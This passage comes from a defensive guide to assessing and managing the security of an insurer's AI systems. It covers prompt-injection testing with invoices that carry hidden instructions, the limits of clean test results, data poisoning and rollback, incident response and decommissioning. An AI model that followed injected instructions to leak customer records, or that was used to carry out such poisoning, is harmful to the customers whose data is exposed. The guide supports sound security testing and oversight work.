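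4. Run the test with an ordinary invoice, then many times with one that contains hidden instructions.
5. Report the number of attempts, the success rate, the versions of the model and system prompt, and the text that the assistant retrieved.

Each test must be repeated because a language model can respond differently to the same input. If the plumber receives a record in 12 of 200 attempts, the test has succeeded, even though nobody stole a password. If the attack works only when replies may contain outside links, Allahbakhsh and colleagues call the result conditional. If the assistant follows the instructions in the invoice but no record gets out, they call it a susceptibility. An assistant that misreads a legitimate invoice has made an ordinary error, which is a matter for quality control.

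The proposal gives testers a way to report harm that a search for stolen passwords would miss. But the paper is conceptual and has only one imagined example, so there is no evidence yet that different testers would reach the same verdict. The results also depend on the list of objectives. If the insurer left false promises of cover off the list, a tester could produce dozens of them without recording a successful attack. The insurer should also take susceptibilities seriously, because a new feature could turn one into a leak.

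### Reading a clean result

A test that finds no successful attack is evidence only about the attacks the testers tried and the version they tested. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 300 failures, an attack might still work 1% of the time, and an attacker who tried it 100 times would then have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

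Even that limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. A real attacker can study the failures, change method and continue for months, while a hired team usually has a week or two. Canary records that trigger no alert are also weak evidence that nothing was stolen, since a thief may have taken other records or never used the stolen ones. The insurer should lower a likelihood estimate after a clean test only if the testers had at least the access, time and skill it expects of the attacker. It should not remove a restriction on what the assistant can reach just because a filter passed a test.

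### Events that reopen the analysis

Some changes make earlier results unreliable straight away:

| Event | What may have changed | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The model may have lost correct behaviour or learned from false claims | Results on verified claims, compared with earlier versions |
| A new supplier model | Every earlier test result for the model | All attack tests, and the supplier's retention terms |
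| A new data source | Who can write to the system, and how sensitive its data is | The list of writers and the data grades |
| Opening an interface to the public | Who can attack, and how many queries they can send | Attacker profiles and query limits |
| Giving the model tools | What an injected instruction can do | The permissions of each tool, alone and in combination |
| A change of host | Who can read the data and weights | Isolation, access rights and deletion by the old host |
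| A published attack | The skill and money an attacker needs | Whether the attack works on a test copy |

The NCSC warns that a retrained model's answers may differ most on unusual inputs that the old model barely handled. ETSI recommends a new security test after any major update. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that AI agents combine tools and data sources while they work, so the conditions that lead to an incident may never have occurred during testing.

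These triggers work only if the analyst hears about the change. The insurer could add the seven events to the form that staff complete before any release or purchase, so that a "yes" to any of them blocks the change until the analyst has reviewed it. A small change might need an hour's check, while adding payment tools to System B would need a new analysis.

Other risks grow without any decision by the insurer, so it also needs fixed dates. Its schedule might be:

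| How often | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | Check for unexpected logins and copies | Scan from outside, and ask questions with known answers |
| Weekly | Check 200 random unflagged claims | Read a sample of replies |
| Quarterly | Test the retrained version and hold an incident exercise | Repeat the attack tests and hold an incident exercise |
| Yearly | Repeat the full analysis, hire independent testers and restore the system from a backup | The same |

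At the yearly review, each manager should renew or withdraw every risk acceptance. One that has expired counts as an open risk.

### When an attack succeeds

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) adapts ordinary incident response to AI systems. It advises responders to copy the evidence before containing the attack. For System B, that evidence is the logs, the system prompt, the retrieval store and the weights. Responders also need the original replies, because the model may answer the same question differently the next time.

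Records may be leaking while the copy is made, so the insurer should prepare a command that saves the current state within minutes. If that is still too slow, it can disconnect the assistant from customer records before copying and leave the computers running to preserve the contents of their memory.

Containment depends on the attack. If an invoice contains hidden instructions, staff can remove it from the retrieval store and block similar files. If someone has stolen a key, staff must replace it. If System A has learned from poisoned claims, staff can roll it back to a version from before the poisoning. Rolling back wouldn't help with a malicious invoice, because the earlier version would probably follow the same instructions. A tester should repeat the original attack before staff reopen the system.

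Somebody must be able to make these decisions at any hour. In the Coalition for Secure AI's sample plan, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, engineers carry it out, and lawyers are consulted. An insurer in the EU may have to report an incident under both data protection law and DORA, the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance, so it should find out the deadlines in advance.

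The insurer would need more detailed records if it gave System B tools. Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts to list what investigators need after an attack on an agent. The list includes what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, which tools it used, and which tasks it passed to other agents. Without those records, an investigator might see the final harmful action but not the document that caused it several steps earlier.

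The Coalition for Secure AI recommends reviewing an incident within one to two weeks of resolving it and assigning an owner to each improvement. The insurer should also use the review to correct its estimates. If it had expected prompt injection to succeed six times a year but found six cases in March alone, it would need to change its risk ranking.

### Retiring a system

The insurer should begin by revoking access. Staff accounts, supplier keys and the account that reads the retrieval store can all stay active after the assistant is shut down, and an intruder can easily go unnoticed in an old account that nobody regularly uses.

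Next, the insurer decides what to keep. The NCSC suggests considering how long an owner may need to explain or defend decisions based on a model, and whether that would require its logs, weights or training data. A claimant might sue years after System A flagged a claim. The insurer could keep one encrypted, offline copy of each version it used, set a date for deleting it, and require two people to agree before anyone opens it.

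The insurer should delete everything else, including backups, test copies and files held by suppliers. ETSI requires the people responsible for the data to take part in the deletion, which must cover configuration details as well as data. If the insurer encrypted the files, it can make them unreadable, even on a forgotten disk, by destroying every copy of the key.

Parts of a retired system can remain useful to an attacker. The insurer can't delete weights that somebody has already stolen or a copy that a competitor has trained. System A's replacement will probably be trained on many of the same claims, so a fraud ring could use the old weights to practise against it. The insurer should therefore protect the old weights for as long as the replacement is in service. It should also keep paying for System B's web address, because anyone who bought it could imitate the assistant and ask customers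 for their details.

### How assessments go wrong

The most common failure is probably doing the assessment only once. Clear signs are a report that names a model version that is no longer running, or a risk accepted by a manager who has since left. Another sign is an action that stays unfinished through several reviews in a row, usually because nobody has the time or money to complete it.

Some teams assess the model but not the system around it. Their report may include accuracy figures under attack but omit who can edit the retrieval store. The company in the facial recognition case could have had a very robust model and still left its training data open to anyone. An analyst can check for this gap by tracing one real request through the system and seeing whether the assessment mentions every program and store the request passes through.

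Other assessments leave out an attacker. If every profile describes a stranger on the internet, the team has probably forgotten its own staff, contractors and suppliers. Claims handlers often know how they would cheat the system, and asking them takes little time. If an attempted fraud doesn't match any of the profiles, the insurer needs a new profile, even if it lost no money.

If the red team never succeeds, the insurer should also check who chose the targets and what they put off limits, because the tests may have become too easy to pass. A team that isn't allowed to touch the live retrieval store, send documents as a supplier or borrow a staff account can't test the attack routes that matter most to System B.
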